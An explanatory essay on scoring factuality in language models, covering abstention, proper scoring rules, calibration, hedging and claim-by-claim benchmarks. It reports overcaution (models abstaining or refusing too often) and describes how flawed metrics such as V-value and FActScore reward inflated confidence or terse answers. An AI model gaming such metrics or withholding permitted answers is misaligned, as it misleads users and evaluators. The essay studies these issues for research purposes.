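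On 27 August 2026, Epoch AI added the instruction that describes the benchmark as a guessing game. It had compared nine wordings and the bare question on 12 models. The models it retested went from declining to answer 15 per cent of questions on average to under 1 per cent, and Epoch AI retired the old scores.

Jackson and colleagues give models the opposite instruction, that abstaining is better than being wrong. To see how much this can matter, suppose three models would each get 40 out of 100 questions right if they had to guess. Model A answers everything even when it can abstain. Model B abstains on 50 questions at random, and model C abstains mainly on the ones it would get wrong.

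| Model | Right when forced to guess | Right when free to abstain | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 60 | 0 | −20 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 30 | 50 | −10 |
| C | 40 | 35 | 15 | 50 | 20 |

Epoch AI's method would score the three models equally, while the net score on AA-Omniscience would put C far ahead. Epoch AI's score mainly measures what a model can recall. The net score also depends on how often the model answers and how well it selects which questions to answer. Models B and C answer equally often, but only C is more likely to abstain on questions it would probably get wrong.

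Experimental evidence suggests that a model's willingness to answer is separate from its knowledge. According to *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was 38.6 per cent, although nobody had given it a threshold. A model would behave roughly this way if it lost 0.6 of a point for each error.

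In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models on 500 factual questions and told them to answer only if they were at least 75 per cent likely to be right. On average, they abstained on 20 per cent of the questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91 per cent. The extra line can't have removed any facts from the models, so it changed their willingness to answer.

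Epoch AI's change makes its benchmark a better test of what a model knows but a worse guide to the answers users get. People rarely tell a chatbot that they are playing a guessing game, and without that instruction Claude Haiku 4.5 usually gives no answer to these questions. The new score doesn't reflect this. Publishing results with and without the instruction would show how many correct answers a model withholds out of caution and how many errors it avoids.

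### Training models to abstain

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, first tested whether telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer is enough to make it abstain when unsure. They gave 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions in school maths, medicine and graduate-level science, and told them the penalty, which ranged from 1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99 per cent sure. The models typically abstained on less than 1 per cent of the questions and got over 10 per cent wrong.

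The researchers then built a fixed error penalty into the training reward, a method they call reinforced hesitation. They trained copies of a small model on 80,000 logic puzzles, using a different penalty for each copy. The copy with no penalty almost never abstained and got about 15 per cent of the puzzles wrong. The copy with a penalty of 1 abstained on about 10 per cent of the easier puzzles and 60 per cent of the harder ones, and its errors fell below 2 per cent. The copy with a penalty of 20 abstained on every puzzle.

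They repeated the experiment with a somewhat larger model on competition maths problems. These are the results per 100 problems, with some of the figures worked out from the others:

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6 | 11.4 | About 0 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.3 | About 6 |
| 10 | 62.9 | 2.8 | 34.4 |

With a penalty of 1, the model gave up only one correct answer and avoided five errors. Compared with no penalty, a penalty of 10 lost about 26 correct answers and prevented fewer than 9 errors, which is worthwhile only for someone who thinks an error is about three times as bad as a correct answer is good.

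A single model that adjusts to whatever threshold a user requests would be more convenient. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this by varying the penalty during training and stating it in the question. Abstention rose by only 8 percentage points across the whole range of stated penalties, compared with 34 points between the separately trained models. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had even less success in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. Their model's refusals hardly depended on the requested threshold, and it refused too often even when errors carried no penalty.

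*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* traces that failure to a step in a common training algorithm. The algorithm collects several responses to the same question, then adjusts each response's reward by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose four of eight responses abstain and four are wrong. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the rewards are 0 and −1, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the adjusted scores are +1 and −1. With a penalty of 9, the rewards are 0 and −9, but the mean and standard deviation are also nine times as large, so the adjusted scores and the resulting training signal are the same.

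The new method leaves out the division. Without it, a few very large penalties could dominate the training, because the penalty grows without limit as the requested threshold approaches 100 per cent. The method therefore gradually scales down the rewards for high thresholds during training. Like weighting questions by interest, this scaling leaves the answering threshold unchanged.

As the requested accuracy rose from 10 to 90 per cent, the resulting model's abstention rate rose from about 19 to 49 per cent, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 per cent, still well short of the 90 per cent requested.

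The new model did much worse on factuality benchmarks. On SimpleQA Verified, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell short of the requested level by 38 percentage points on average, compared with 39 for a model trained in the ordinary way. The new model abstained more, which halved its losses from errors, but it was bad at identifying which of its few answers were right. When it had to answer every question, it got fewer than 5 per cent right, so a larger model with more knowledge might do better.

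Moon's results show why a high abstention rate is weak evidence that a model is following a threshold. With the "I abstain" line, raising the stated threshold from 50 to 90 per cent changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without the line, models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold, when they should have abstained more.

Training helped only partly. Moon trained one model to follow thresholds of 50 and 90 per cent, then requested a threshold of 30 per cent, which should have led it to answer more questions. It answered 17 per cent of them, compared with 31 per cent at the 50 per cent threshold. A version trained on four thresholds did answer fewer questions as the threshold rose, but this behaviour was fragile. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the model answered 93 per cent of the questions at a threshold of 75 per cent.

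Another approach is to let the model answer freely and have a separate program decide which answers to show. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using Qwen3-14B, an open model. Twelve training runs on the model itself gave inconclusive results. On TriviaQA, an older set of quiz questions, the separate program did better than a simpler filter based on the model's own confidence. It showed 31 per cent of the answers, compared with 20 per cent for the simpler filter, and 14.5 per cent of the answers it showed were wrong, compared with 23 per cent. But on a different set of questions, it scored slightly below zero, which is worse than showing no answers at all.

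### What an abstention is worth to a user

An abstention is worth whatever the user ends up believing after it. Suppose somebody asks whether antibiotics cure flu (they don't, because a virus causes it), and will believe any answer to degree 0.95. A right answer then has a V-value of 0.95 and a wrong one 0.05. If v is the V-value after an abstention and p is the model's chance of being right, answering is better on average when:

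0.95p + 0.05(1 − p) > v, which is the same as p > (v − 0.05)/0.9

One user is 90 per cent sure that antibiotics cure flu. An abstention leaves this belief unchanged, so v is only 0.1. A wrong answer would make the belief slightly less accurate, but a right one would correct a serious mistake. Answering is therefore better even if the model has only a 6 per cent chance of being right.

Another user has no opinion. After an abstention, there is an 80 per cent chance that this user will check a good medical website, which would leave them with a degree of belief of 0.95 in the truth. Then v is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86, and the model should answer only if it is at least 90 per cent likely to be right. (This assumes that the user wouldn't check the website after getting an answer.) If the user would instead go to a bad forum and come away with a degree of belief of 0.3, v drops to 0.34.

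| User | V-value after an abstention | Answering threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the misconception, looks nowhere else | 0.10 | 6% |
| Has no opinion, looks nowhere else | 0.50 | 50% |
| Has no opinion, probably consults a good source | 0.86 | 90% |
| Has no opinion, probably consults a bad source | 0.34 | 32% |

Only the second user fits Goldman's three-state scheme, in which an abstention is worth 0.5. A benchmark would give an abstention the same score in all four cases. The model usually can't distinguish these users either, so its best threshold depends on how common each kind of user is and which other sources they have.

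In a maths experiment, Mohamadi and colleagues arranged their models in a chain, starting with the most cautious, and passed each problem on until a model answered it. The most cautious model solved about 63 per cent of the problems alone, but the whole chain solved 90 per cent, with an average of only 1.58 attempts per problem. Most of the first model's abstentions were therefore valuable, because another model could usually solve the problem.

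The last model in the chain had trained without a penalty and almost never abstained. Without this model, the chain got 88.5 per cent of the problems right and 6.9 per cent wrong, and left 4.6 per cent unanswered. Adding it raised correct answers by 1.4 percentage points and errors by 3.1, so it was right on only about a third of the problems that reached it. The chain should have stopped one model earlier, unless a correct answer does more than twice as much good as an error does harm.

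If a chatbot abstains too often, people may also turn to a source like that last model. AVA, an AI research tool for policy and development work, says "I don't know" when it lacks evidence. *Learning from AVA* (2026) reports that participants generally welcomed this in high-stakes work, and one called it "half of the answer". Another said they would just use Google if AVA kept doing it. This is only one person's prediction, and a web search may lead to a better source than the chatbot. The greater danger is that people will switch to a chatbot that always answers.

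Users seem to dislike abstentions more than errors. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people a series of responses to questions from TruthfulQA. Everyone saw true and false answers, and most participants also saw refusals. Participants were most satisfied with the true answers, but they preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the true ones. Explaining a refusal helped only when refusals were infrequent. The researchers measured satisfaction rather than where people would go next, but a developer who trains a model on users' ratings could easily end up rewarding confident mistakes.

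Other evidence suggests that people would often be better off with no answer than with a wrong one. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) chose questions on which an AI gave wrong advice. People with access to the AI almost stopped saying they didn't know. They answered correctly about a third as often as people without access, and were nearly twice as confident. This is an extreme case because the questions were chosen to mislead the AI, but it shows how much harm an abstention can prevent.

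An abstention can also affect how people treat the answers a model does give. Nahar and colleagues found no sign that occasional refusals made people think a system's answers were more accurate. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on personal finance decisions in which an AI adviser withheld advice on some decisions at random and gave sound advice on the rest. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of this advice than similar people whose adviser never abstained, apparently because they found the abstaining adviser less tiring to deal with. People who considered themselves less knowledgeable tended to accept less of it. For them, an abstention on one question may reduce the value of a correct answer to the next, and a benchmark that scores each response separately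 can't measure this.

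## Degrees of confidence

Two models may give the same date for somebody's birthday, although one is 51 per cent sure of it and the other 99 per cent sure. A factuality benchmark scores both answers the same. The difference in confidence matters to users, because someone who knows that the model is only 51 per cent sure has a reason to check the date.

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. Model A's answers all sound equally confident. Model B labels 50 of its answers nearly certain, of which 49 are right, and the other 50 doubtful, of which 11 are right. Both models have an accuracy of 60 per cent and a net score of 20 (right answers minus wrong ones). But a user who checks model B's 50 doubtful answers will catch 39 of its 40 errors, while checking 50 of model A's answers at random will catch about 20.

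Kalai and colleagues object that right-or-wrong grading gives no credit to answers that express uncertainty, leave out dubious details or ask for clarification. One remedy is to ask the model for a probability and score that instead. Goldman designed V-value for degrees of belief, but it has a serious defect when used to score such probabilities.

### Why V-value favours exaggeration

Suppose a forecaster is 70 per cent sure that it will rain, and her employer pays her according to the V-value of whatever probability she reports. If she reports x, her expected V-value is 0.7x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.3 + 0.4x, which rises with x. An honest report of 0.7 has an expected value of 0.58, while a false claim to be certain has one of 0.70.

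A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's real probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one. V-value is not proper. The best-known strictly proper rule is the Brier score, which meteorologists have used to assess forecasts since 1950. It is a penalty equal to the square of the difference between the reported probability and the truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If a forecaster's real probability is 0.7 and the reported probability is x, the expected penalty is 0.7(1 − x)² + 0.3x².

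| Reported chance of rain | Expected V-value (higher is better) | Expected Brier penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Under V-value, raising confidence in rain from 0.9 to 1 gains 0.1 if it rains and loses 0.1 if it doesn't, so anyone who thinks rain is more likely than not should do it. Because the Brier score squares the error, the same change lowers the penalty by 0.01 if it rains but raises it by 0.19 if it doesn't.

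Joyce (2009), in *Accuracy and Coherence*, considers a whole family of penalties that raise the distance from the truth to some power. The Brier score uses the power 2. V-value is 1 minus the plain distance, so it belongs to the family with a power of 1. Joyce's formula gives the best report for each power, which for somebody who is 70 per cent sure works out as follows:

| Power | Best report |
|---|---|
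| 1 (V-value) | 100% |
| 1.5 | 84% |
| 2 (Brier) | 70% |
| 3 | 60% |

Among scores that raise the gap between stated confidence and the actual outcome to some power, only the Brier score, which squares the gap, rewards people most for stating their true confidence at every level. Lower powers encourage people to sound more sure than they are, and higher powers encourage them to sound less sure.

Joyce illustrates the problem with a fair die. For each of the six faces, a sensible person believes to degree 5/6 that it won't come up on the next throw. Whichever face comes up, five of these beliefs will have a V-value of 5/6 and one a V-value of 1/6, for a mean of about 0.72. Someone who is certain that none of the six faces will come up holds an absurd set of beliefs, but five of them will be true, so their mean V-value is about 0.83. The absurd beliefs therefore always score higher than the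 sensible ones on Goldman's measure. The Brier score reverses the order, with a mean penalty of about 0.14 for the sensible beliefs and 0.17 for the absurd ones.

### Criticism of Goldman's measure

Michael DePaul criticised Goldman in 2004 for a measure that pushes people's degrees of belief to extremes, which he called "epistemic swashbuckling". Fallis and Liddell had already argued in *Further results on inquiry and truth possession* (2002) that every scientifically acceptable measure of how much truth somebody possesses is a proper scoring rule.

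If they are right, the problem affects not only Goldman's formula but also his theorem with Shaked that a person who updates correctly on good evidence can expect to move towards the truth, whatever the truth is. Fallis and Liddell show that the theorem depends on a mathematical condition that no proper scoring rule with a maximum penalty satisfies.

Suppose the patient from the earlier example, whose test is right 80 per cent of the time, is ill and already 90 per cent sure of it. A positive result will raise his belief to about 0.97, and a negative one will lower it to about 0.69. His expected V-value rises from 0.90 to about 0.92, as the theorem implies. But his expected Brier penalty nearly doubles, from 0.010 to about 0.020, because the Brier score penalizes the occasional large error heavily.

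The patient still has good reason to take the test. He thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that he is healthy, in which case the test will probably correct a serious error. When both possibilities are weighted by his own odds, the test lowers his expected penalty from 0.09 to about 0.075. Fallis and Liddell's weaker result is that, for many acceptable measures, an experiment is only "subjectively" expected to bring a person closer to the truth. In *Goldman on probabilistic inference* (2002), Fallis adds that getting closer to the truth in Goldman's sense is not quite as valuable as it might sound.

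Repairing the measure also changes how groups score. According to *We Ought to Agree* (2012), once Goldman's framework is modified to handle degrees of belief, any group whose members disagree can become more accurate by averaging their opinions. Goldman's four people began with degrees of belief of 0.40, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.20 in a true proposition. If they all adopt the average, 0.55, the group's V-value stays the same, but its mean Brier penalty drops from 0.275 to about 0.20. It would drop by the same amount if the proposition were false. Nobody has gathered any new evidence, and the person who began at 0.90 has moved away from the truth, so averaging can be good for the group without being reasonable for its members.

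### Measuring a belief and eliciting one

Goldman's defenders can reply that he was measuring how good a belief is, not designing a way to get people to reveal one. Joyce draws the same distinction. An economist treats a scoring rule as a set of payments and worries about the incentives it creates, while a philosopher can use one to assess somebody's beliefs without supposing that the person is trying to score well. People don't generally choose their degrees of belief anyway. A forecaster who is 70 per cent sure of rain can't become certain just because certainty would score better, though she can say that she is certain.

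Joyce nevertheless thinks that good measures should be proper. If the forecaster accepts V-value as the measure of a good belief, she must expect certainty to be better than her own degree of confidence. Her opinions then give her a reason not to rely on them. Joyce compares this to Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying "It is raining, but I don't believe it".

There is also a practical argument from the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein, who values a degree of belief by the decisions it might guide and uses a theorem by Mark Schervish to show that this method produces a proper scoring rule. For example, suppose somebody will face one decision that depends on whether a claim is true, and will act on the claim if their confidence exceeds some threshold c. They lose c if they act on a falsehood and 1 − c if they fail to act on a truth. If every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely, a person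 with confidence x has an expected loss of (1 − x)²/2 when the claim is true and x²/2 when it is false, which is exactly half the Brier score.

Strictly proper rules are the most common choice in arguments of this kind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*. But Daoust and Côté-Bouchard, in *Epistemic Consequentialism, Veritism, and Scoring Rules*, deny that veritism requires them. They point out that rules that raise the error to the power 1.5 or 3 also give the best score to someone who is certain of every truth and the worst to someone who is certain of every falsehood. Both rules reward any move towards the truth. Joyce's argument depends on valuing coherence or self-trust, which a veritist who values only accuracy cannot consistently treat as good in themselves.

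Daoust and Côté-Bouchard also give a case where intuition favours a confident source. Two weather channels forecast three events, all of which happen. The first channel gave chances of 60, 50 and 40 per cent, and the second gave 100, 100 and 10 per cent. They would rather watch the second channel, but the first does slightly better on the Brier score, with a total penalty of 0.77 against 0.81. V-value matches their preference, with 2.1 for the second channel and 1.5 for the first.

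This defence works reasonably well for Goldman's own project of comparing practices by the beliefs they produce, but it does not make V-value a good way to score a language model's stated probabilities. Developers adjust models to score well, so the economist's worry about incentives applies in full. A model trained to maximise V-value would learn to report certainty in any answer to which it assigned a probability above 50 per cent. A benchmark that scores probabilities therefore needs a proper scoring rule, even if Goldman was right about the value of belief.

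### Calibration

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of being right. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30 per cent of the days she gives a 30 per cent chance of rain, on 80 per cent of the days she gives an 80 per cent chance, and so on.

Calibration is not enough to make a source useful. Suppose three models each answer 100 questions and get 40 right. Model A assigns 40 per cent confidence to every answer. Model B assigns 70 per cent to half of its answers, of which 35 are right, and 10 per cent to the other half, of which 5 are right. Model C assigns 90 per cent to every answer.

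| Model | Gap between confidence and accuracy | Mean Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.24 |
| B | 0 | 0.15 |
| C | 50 points | 0.49 |

Models A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but model A's confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to trust. The Brier score distinguishes the two models because it is the sum of two quantities. The first is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, which is 0.25 for model C and zero for the others. The second is how much correctness varies among answers with the same stated confidence, which is lower for model B because B tends to give correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones.

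A badly calibrated source can also be closer to the truth than a well-calibrated one. In an example from Daoust and Côté-Bouchard, Bonnie and Clyde have two mushrooms in their garden and know that half are wholesome. The first is wholesome and the second is not. Bonnie gives each a 50 per cent chance of being wholesome, so she is perfectly calibrated. Clyde gives 90 per cent to the first and 20 per cent to the second. His figures don't match the frequencies, but both are much closer to the truth than hers.

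Goldman considered and rejected calibration as a standard for degrees of belief in 1986, but by 2012 he had shown some sympathy for it. For a veritist, calibration is best seen as a means to true belief. A calibrated probability can help a user only if it varies with the model's chance of being right.

### How benchmarks test calibration

Wei and colleagues tested calibration on SimpleQA in two ways. First, they asked models for a best guess and a percentage confidence, sorted the answers into 15 bands by confidence, and compared each band's confidence with its accuracy. Second, they asked a model the same question many times and took how often it gave an answer as a sign of its confidence. By this measure, a model that names Weghorst in 80 out of 100 attempts is 80 per cent sure.

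Answers with higher stated confidence were more often right, but Wei and colleagues saw a lot of room for improvement in the models' calibration. On both tests, o1-preview was better calibrated than the smaller o1-mini, and GPT-4o was better calibrated than GPT-4o-mini. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024), a similar benchmark in Chinese, also found that larger models were better calibrated, in a comparison of four sizes of the open model Qwen2.5. Every model it tested was overconfident when its stated confidence was above 50 per cent.

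These models are old, and measured calibration also depends on how a model is asked for its confidence. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) compared models' stated confidence with the probabilities they assign internally to their answers. Claude 1 was worse than OpenAI's models at putting its confidence into words, although its internal probabilities were about as well calibrated as those of GPT-3.5. Claude 2's stated confidence was better calibrated than its internal probabilities. A single calibration figure can therefore reflect the method of asking as much as the model.

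Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions that Phan, Gatti and colleagues released in 2025, also requires a confidence rating with every answer. GPT-4o got about 3 per cent of the questions right and had a calibration error of about 90 per cent, so its confidence ratings must have been close to 100 per cent for nearly every answer.

Figures like this partly reflect how designers choose questions. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model says it is 80 per cent sure of 1,000 answers, and 800 of them are right. To make the test harder, a designer then removes half of the questions the model got right. That leaves 400 right answers and 200 wrong ones, an accuracy of 67 per cent, so the model now looks overconfident by 13 points. SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam both exclude questions that existing models could answer.

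More recent results still point to overconfidence. When Kalai and colleagues offered 75 or 90 per cent credit for abstaining, all four of their larger models would have scored higher by never answering. They take this as a sign of strong overconfidence, although some models may have ignored the instruction.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why models might start out well calibrated in a different sense, as predictors of text. If a model consistently gave too much probability to the texts it considers likely, scaling those probabilities down would reduce its pretraining loss, so pretraining tends to remove the mismatch. Their result about birthdays applies to models calibrated in this way, and they conclude that a model that never hallucinated would be poorly calibrated. A model that hallucinates can still state its confidence honestly. For example, it could write a wrong date and correctly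 add that the date had only a 5 per cent chance of being right.

### Training for honest probabilities

In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues put the Brier score directly into a model's training. Ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with known answers gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the model loses nothing by sounding certain. They had the model state a confidence q after each answer and used this reward:

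reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

If a model's reward is its correctness (1 or 0) minus the squared difference between its correctness and its stated confidence, a model with a 70 per cent chance of being right can expect a reward of 0.49 if it states 70 per cent and 0.40 if it states 100 per cent. If the penalty were the plain difference, as in V-value, it could expect 0.28 for stating 70 per cent and 0.40 for stating 100 per cent, so training would teach it to exaggerate its confidence.

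The reward must also not favour answers the model knows are wrong. When the model states its confidence honestly, its expected reward is the square of its chance of being right, so the most probable answer is always the best one to give. The logarithmic score is also a strictly proper rule, but it lacks this advantage. Its penalty grows without limit as a model becomes more confident in a falsehood. If it replaced the Brier term, a model with a 30 per cent chance of being right would expect about −0.31 for an honest attempt, but 0 for an obviously false answer with a stated confidence of zero.

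Damani and colleagues trained a small open model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. With the ordinary reward, the model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 37 percentage points on average. Adding the Brier term reduced the difference to 3 points and left accuracy about the same, at just over 60 per cent. On maths problems, the difference fell from 26 points to 10. The model trained with the Brier term was less well calibrated on kinds of question it had not trained on, but still better calibrated than the model trained with the ordinary reward.

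This is a large gain with almost no loss of correct answers. The result also suggests that the overconfidence of ordinary models comes at least partly from what developers reward, and that models can learn to report their chances of being right much more accurately. The experiment used small models, so it does not show how well the method works on the systems most people use.

### Confidence in words

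Chatbots rarely give percentages unless someone asks. They write "probably", "I believe" or "it may have been", but a scoring rule needs a number. When a claim marked "probably" is false, the Brier penalty is 0.36 if the word means 60 per cent and 0.81 if it means 90 per cent.

An evaluator could assign a probability to each phrase by surveying how people understand it. But people differ, and the same word can suggest different chances in a weather forecast and a diagnosis. Alternatively, the evaluator could use the model's record and let "probably" mean whatever proportion of its "probably" answers are right. This makes the model calibrated by definition. If only 40 per cent of its "almost certainly" answers were right, the phrase would mean 40 per cent, and the evaluator would miss that the phrase misleads ordinary readers.

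Most graders ignore hedging. SimpleQA marks a hesitant answer correct or incorrect just as it would a confident one, but AbstentionBench can count it as an abstention. The same hesitant reply could therefore lose a point on SimpleQA and count as good behaviour on AbstentionBench.

Neither treatment rewards a model for hedging at the right times. If hedges don't affect the verdict, a model scores the same whether it hedges every answer or none. If they excuse errors without reducing the credit for right answers, it should hedge every answer. A good rule would make a hedge reduce both the penalty for a wrong answer and the reward for a right one, as the Brier score does for numerical probabilities. Kalai and colleagues describe their division of responses into correct, incorrect and abstaining as deliberately simple, and would like evaluations to handle phrases such as "I would guess".

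Some researchers ask the narrower question of whether a model's wording matches its internal uncertainty. They can estimate that uncertainty by sampling many answers to the same question and measuring how much the answers agree. If a model gives five different dates in ten attempts, it should not state any of them without hedging. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested a wide range of models and found that they largely failed to match their wording to their uncertainty. Asking them to express uncertainty helped only slightly, but more elaborate instructions, based on how people reflect on their own thinking, improved the match by up to 61 per cent.

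A model's stated confidence can match its internal uncertainty and still be a poor guide to the truth. A model that has absorbed a common misconception may give the same false answer in all ten attempts, and on this test it should then state that answer firmly. Liu and colleagues also found that existing methods for matching confidence to accuracy can worsen its match with internal uncertainty. Where the two aims conflict, a veritist should prefer the match with accuracy, because it lets users judge how likely the answer is to be true.

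## Long answers: errors, omissions and misleading truths

A chatbot asked for a biography usually writes several paragraphs. One wrong date among forty correct details doesn't make the whole text false, so evaluators divide a long answer into separate claims and grade each one, instead of giving the answer a single grade of "correct" or "incorrect".

### Scoring a text claim by claim

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) sets out the method that much later work follows. Its unit is the "atomic fact", a short statement that contains one piece of information and may be true or false. Whole sentences are too coarse a unit because ChatGPT's contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40 per cent of them mixed supported and unsupported information.

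Suppose a model writes this biography:

"Marie Curie was a physicist, born in Warsaw in 1867. She moved to Paris in 1891. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband, Pierre, and won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911. She was fond of chess. She died in Geneva in 1934."

The evaluator, who may be a person or another language model, splits the text into ten claims and compares each with Wikipedia:

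| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| She was a physicist | Supported |
| She was born in Warsaw | Supported |
| She was born in 1867 | Supported |
| She moved to Paris in 1891 | Supported |
| She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics | Supported |
| She shared it with her husband, Pierre | Supported |
| She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911 | Supported |
| She was fond of chess | Not supported (no mention of it) |
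| She died in Geneva | Not supported (she died in France) |
| She died in 1934 | Supported |

The source supports eight of the ten claims, so the biography's FActScore is 80 per cent. A model's FActScore is the average over all the responses it gives.

The claims about chess and Geneva count equally against the model, although one is false and the other may be true. Min and colleagues chose this because they wanted to measure agreement with a source that readers trust. The score also depends on how finely the evaluator splits the text. Dividing the claim about the 1903 prize into three (she won a Nobel Prize, it was in physics, it was in 1903) would raise the score to 10 out of 12, or 83 per cent.

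Min and colleagues hired annotators to check biographies of 183 people written by three AI systems. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 42.5 per cent, ChatGPT 58.3 per cent and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5 per cent. The annotators also marked some claims as irrelevant to the biography and, judging by the published percentages, these counted as failures. If those claims were excluded, PerplexityAI would have scored about 85 per cent.

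The calculation leaves out refusals. ChatGPT declined to answer for 14 per cent of the people. This presumably raised its score, because its precision fell from 80 per cent to 16 per cent as the people became more obscure.

FActScore also discourages detail. Adding a claim raises the expected share of supported claims only if its chance of being supported is higher than the current share. Any additional claim less than 80 per cent certain would therefore lower the Curie biography's expected score, while a biography that said only "Marie Curie was a physicist" would score 100 per cent. Min and colleagues acknowledged that FActScore measures precision but not recall, so a model could score well by writing very little.

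### How much truth a reader wants

In 2024 another team released LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that call for long responses on 38 topics, and a checking program called SAFE. According to *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), SAFE splits a response into claims, and for each claim a language model writes a search query and looks at the results. After five searches, the model decides whether the results support the claim.

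The accompanying score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of claims in the response that are supported) and a recall term. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) gives the recall term as min(S/K, 1), where S is the number of supported claims in the response and K is the number needed for full credit.

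Compare the biography above with a longer one in which 30 of 40 claims are supported:

| Target (K) | Short biography (8 of 10) | Long biography (30 of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 16 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 40 | 0.32 | 0.75 |

The short biography scores higher if K is eight, and the long one scores higher if K is sixteen. Choosing K therefore means deciding how many true facts a reader wants, which may be three for somebody writing a photo caption about Curie and a hundred for somebody writing her obituary.

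*Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) reports that LongFact's designers set K at the median number of claims that a group of models produced. This measures completeness against the models' usual output. If models made more claims, K would rise and the short biography would score lower, even though readers' needs had not changed. Jafari and colleagues object that the right number depends on the question and the level of detail requested.

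As long as S is below K, F1@K simplifies to 2S/(number of claims + K). As with SimpleQA's F-score, adding a claim then raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current score. For the short biography, with K at 16, that threshold is about 31 per cent, compared with 80 per cent under FActScore. Neither threshold is based on a judgement about how bad it is to believe something false about Marie Curie.

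Jafari and colleagues replace K with a list of facts. Their program retrieves documents about the question and extracts facts from them. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for how relevant it is to the question and for how central it is to the topic. A response scores higher for covering highly rated facts. This is closer to Fallis's proposal to weight true beliefs by interest, except that a language model estimates the interest.

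Jafari and colleagues conclude that models are better at precision than at completeness. All six models they tested fit this pattern on biographies and on a set of general prompts, but three of the six had higher recall than precision on LongFact. No model's precision on biographies exceeded 14.1 per cent, even though they used the same 183 people as Min and colleagues. Most of the failed claims were missing from the retrieved documents rather than contradicted by them, so the precision figure probably measures overlap with those documents better than it measures truth.

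### Current benchmarks

Google's researchers released a broader set of tests in December 2025. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, average a model's accuracy over four parts:

| Part | Task | Condition for an accurate response | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal | Answer a question about an image | Covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing | 46.9% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
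| Parametric | Answer a short question from memory | Matches the reference answer | 76.4% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Search | Answer a harder question using web search | Matches the reference answer | 83.8% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Grounding | Write a long response based on a document | The document supports every claim, and the response addresses the request | 74.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average, 68.8 per cent. It was almost 7 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro overall but 5 points behind it on Grounding, so a buyer who mainly wanted document summaries would have had reason to choose the older model.

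The Multimodal and Grounding parts grade a response as a whole, and one bad claim is enough to fail it. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a model's description of a photograph of a mural covered all four essential facts but got the colour and position of the artist's signature wrong. The response received no credit, whereas FActScore would have deducted a few points.

This rule penalises long answers heavily. If each claim has a 98 per cent chance of being right and errors are independent, a response with 40 claims has a 45 per cent chance (0.98⁴⁰) of containing no error, although the model would have a FActScore of 98 per cent.

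FACTS also penalises evasion. In another example, a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the response says only that the company "faced challenges". The document supports this claim, but the judges disqualify the response for not giving the reasons, and it counts as inaccurate. This rule sets a minimum for completeness without requiring a set number of facts, but a response can still pass if it answers the question and leaves out one important detail.

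HalluHard tests models in three-turn conversations. Fan and colleagues wrote 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model writes a natural follow-up question after each of the tested model's first two responses. The tested model must cite sources for its claims. Outside programming, the judge samples five claims from each response, looks up the cited sources and checks whether they exist and support the claims. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

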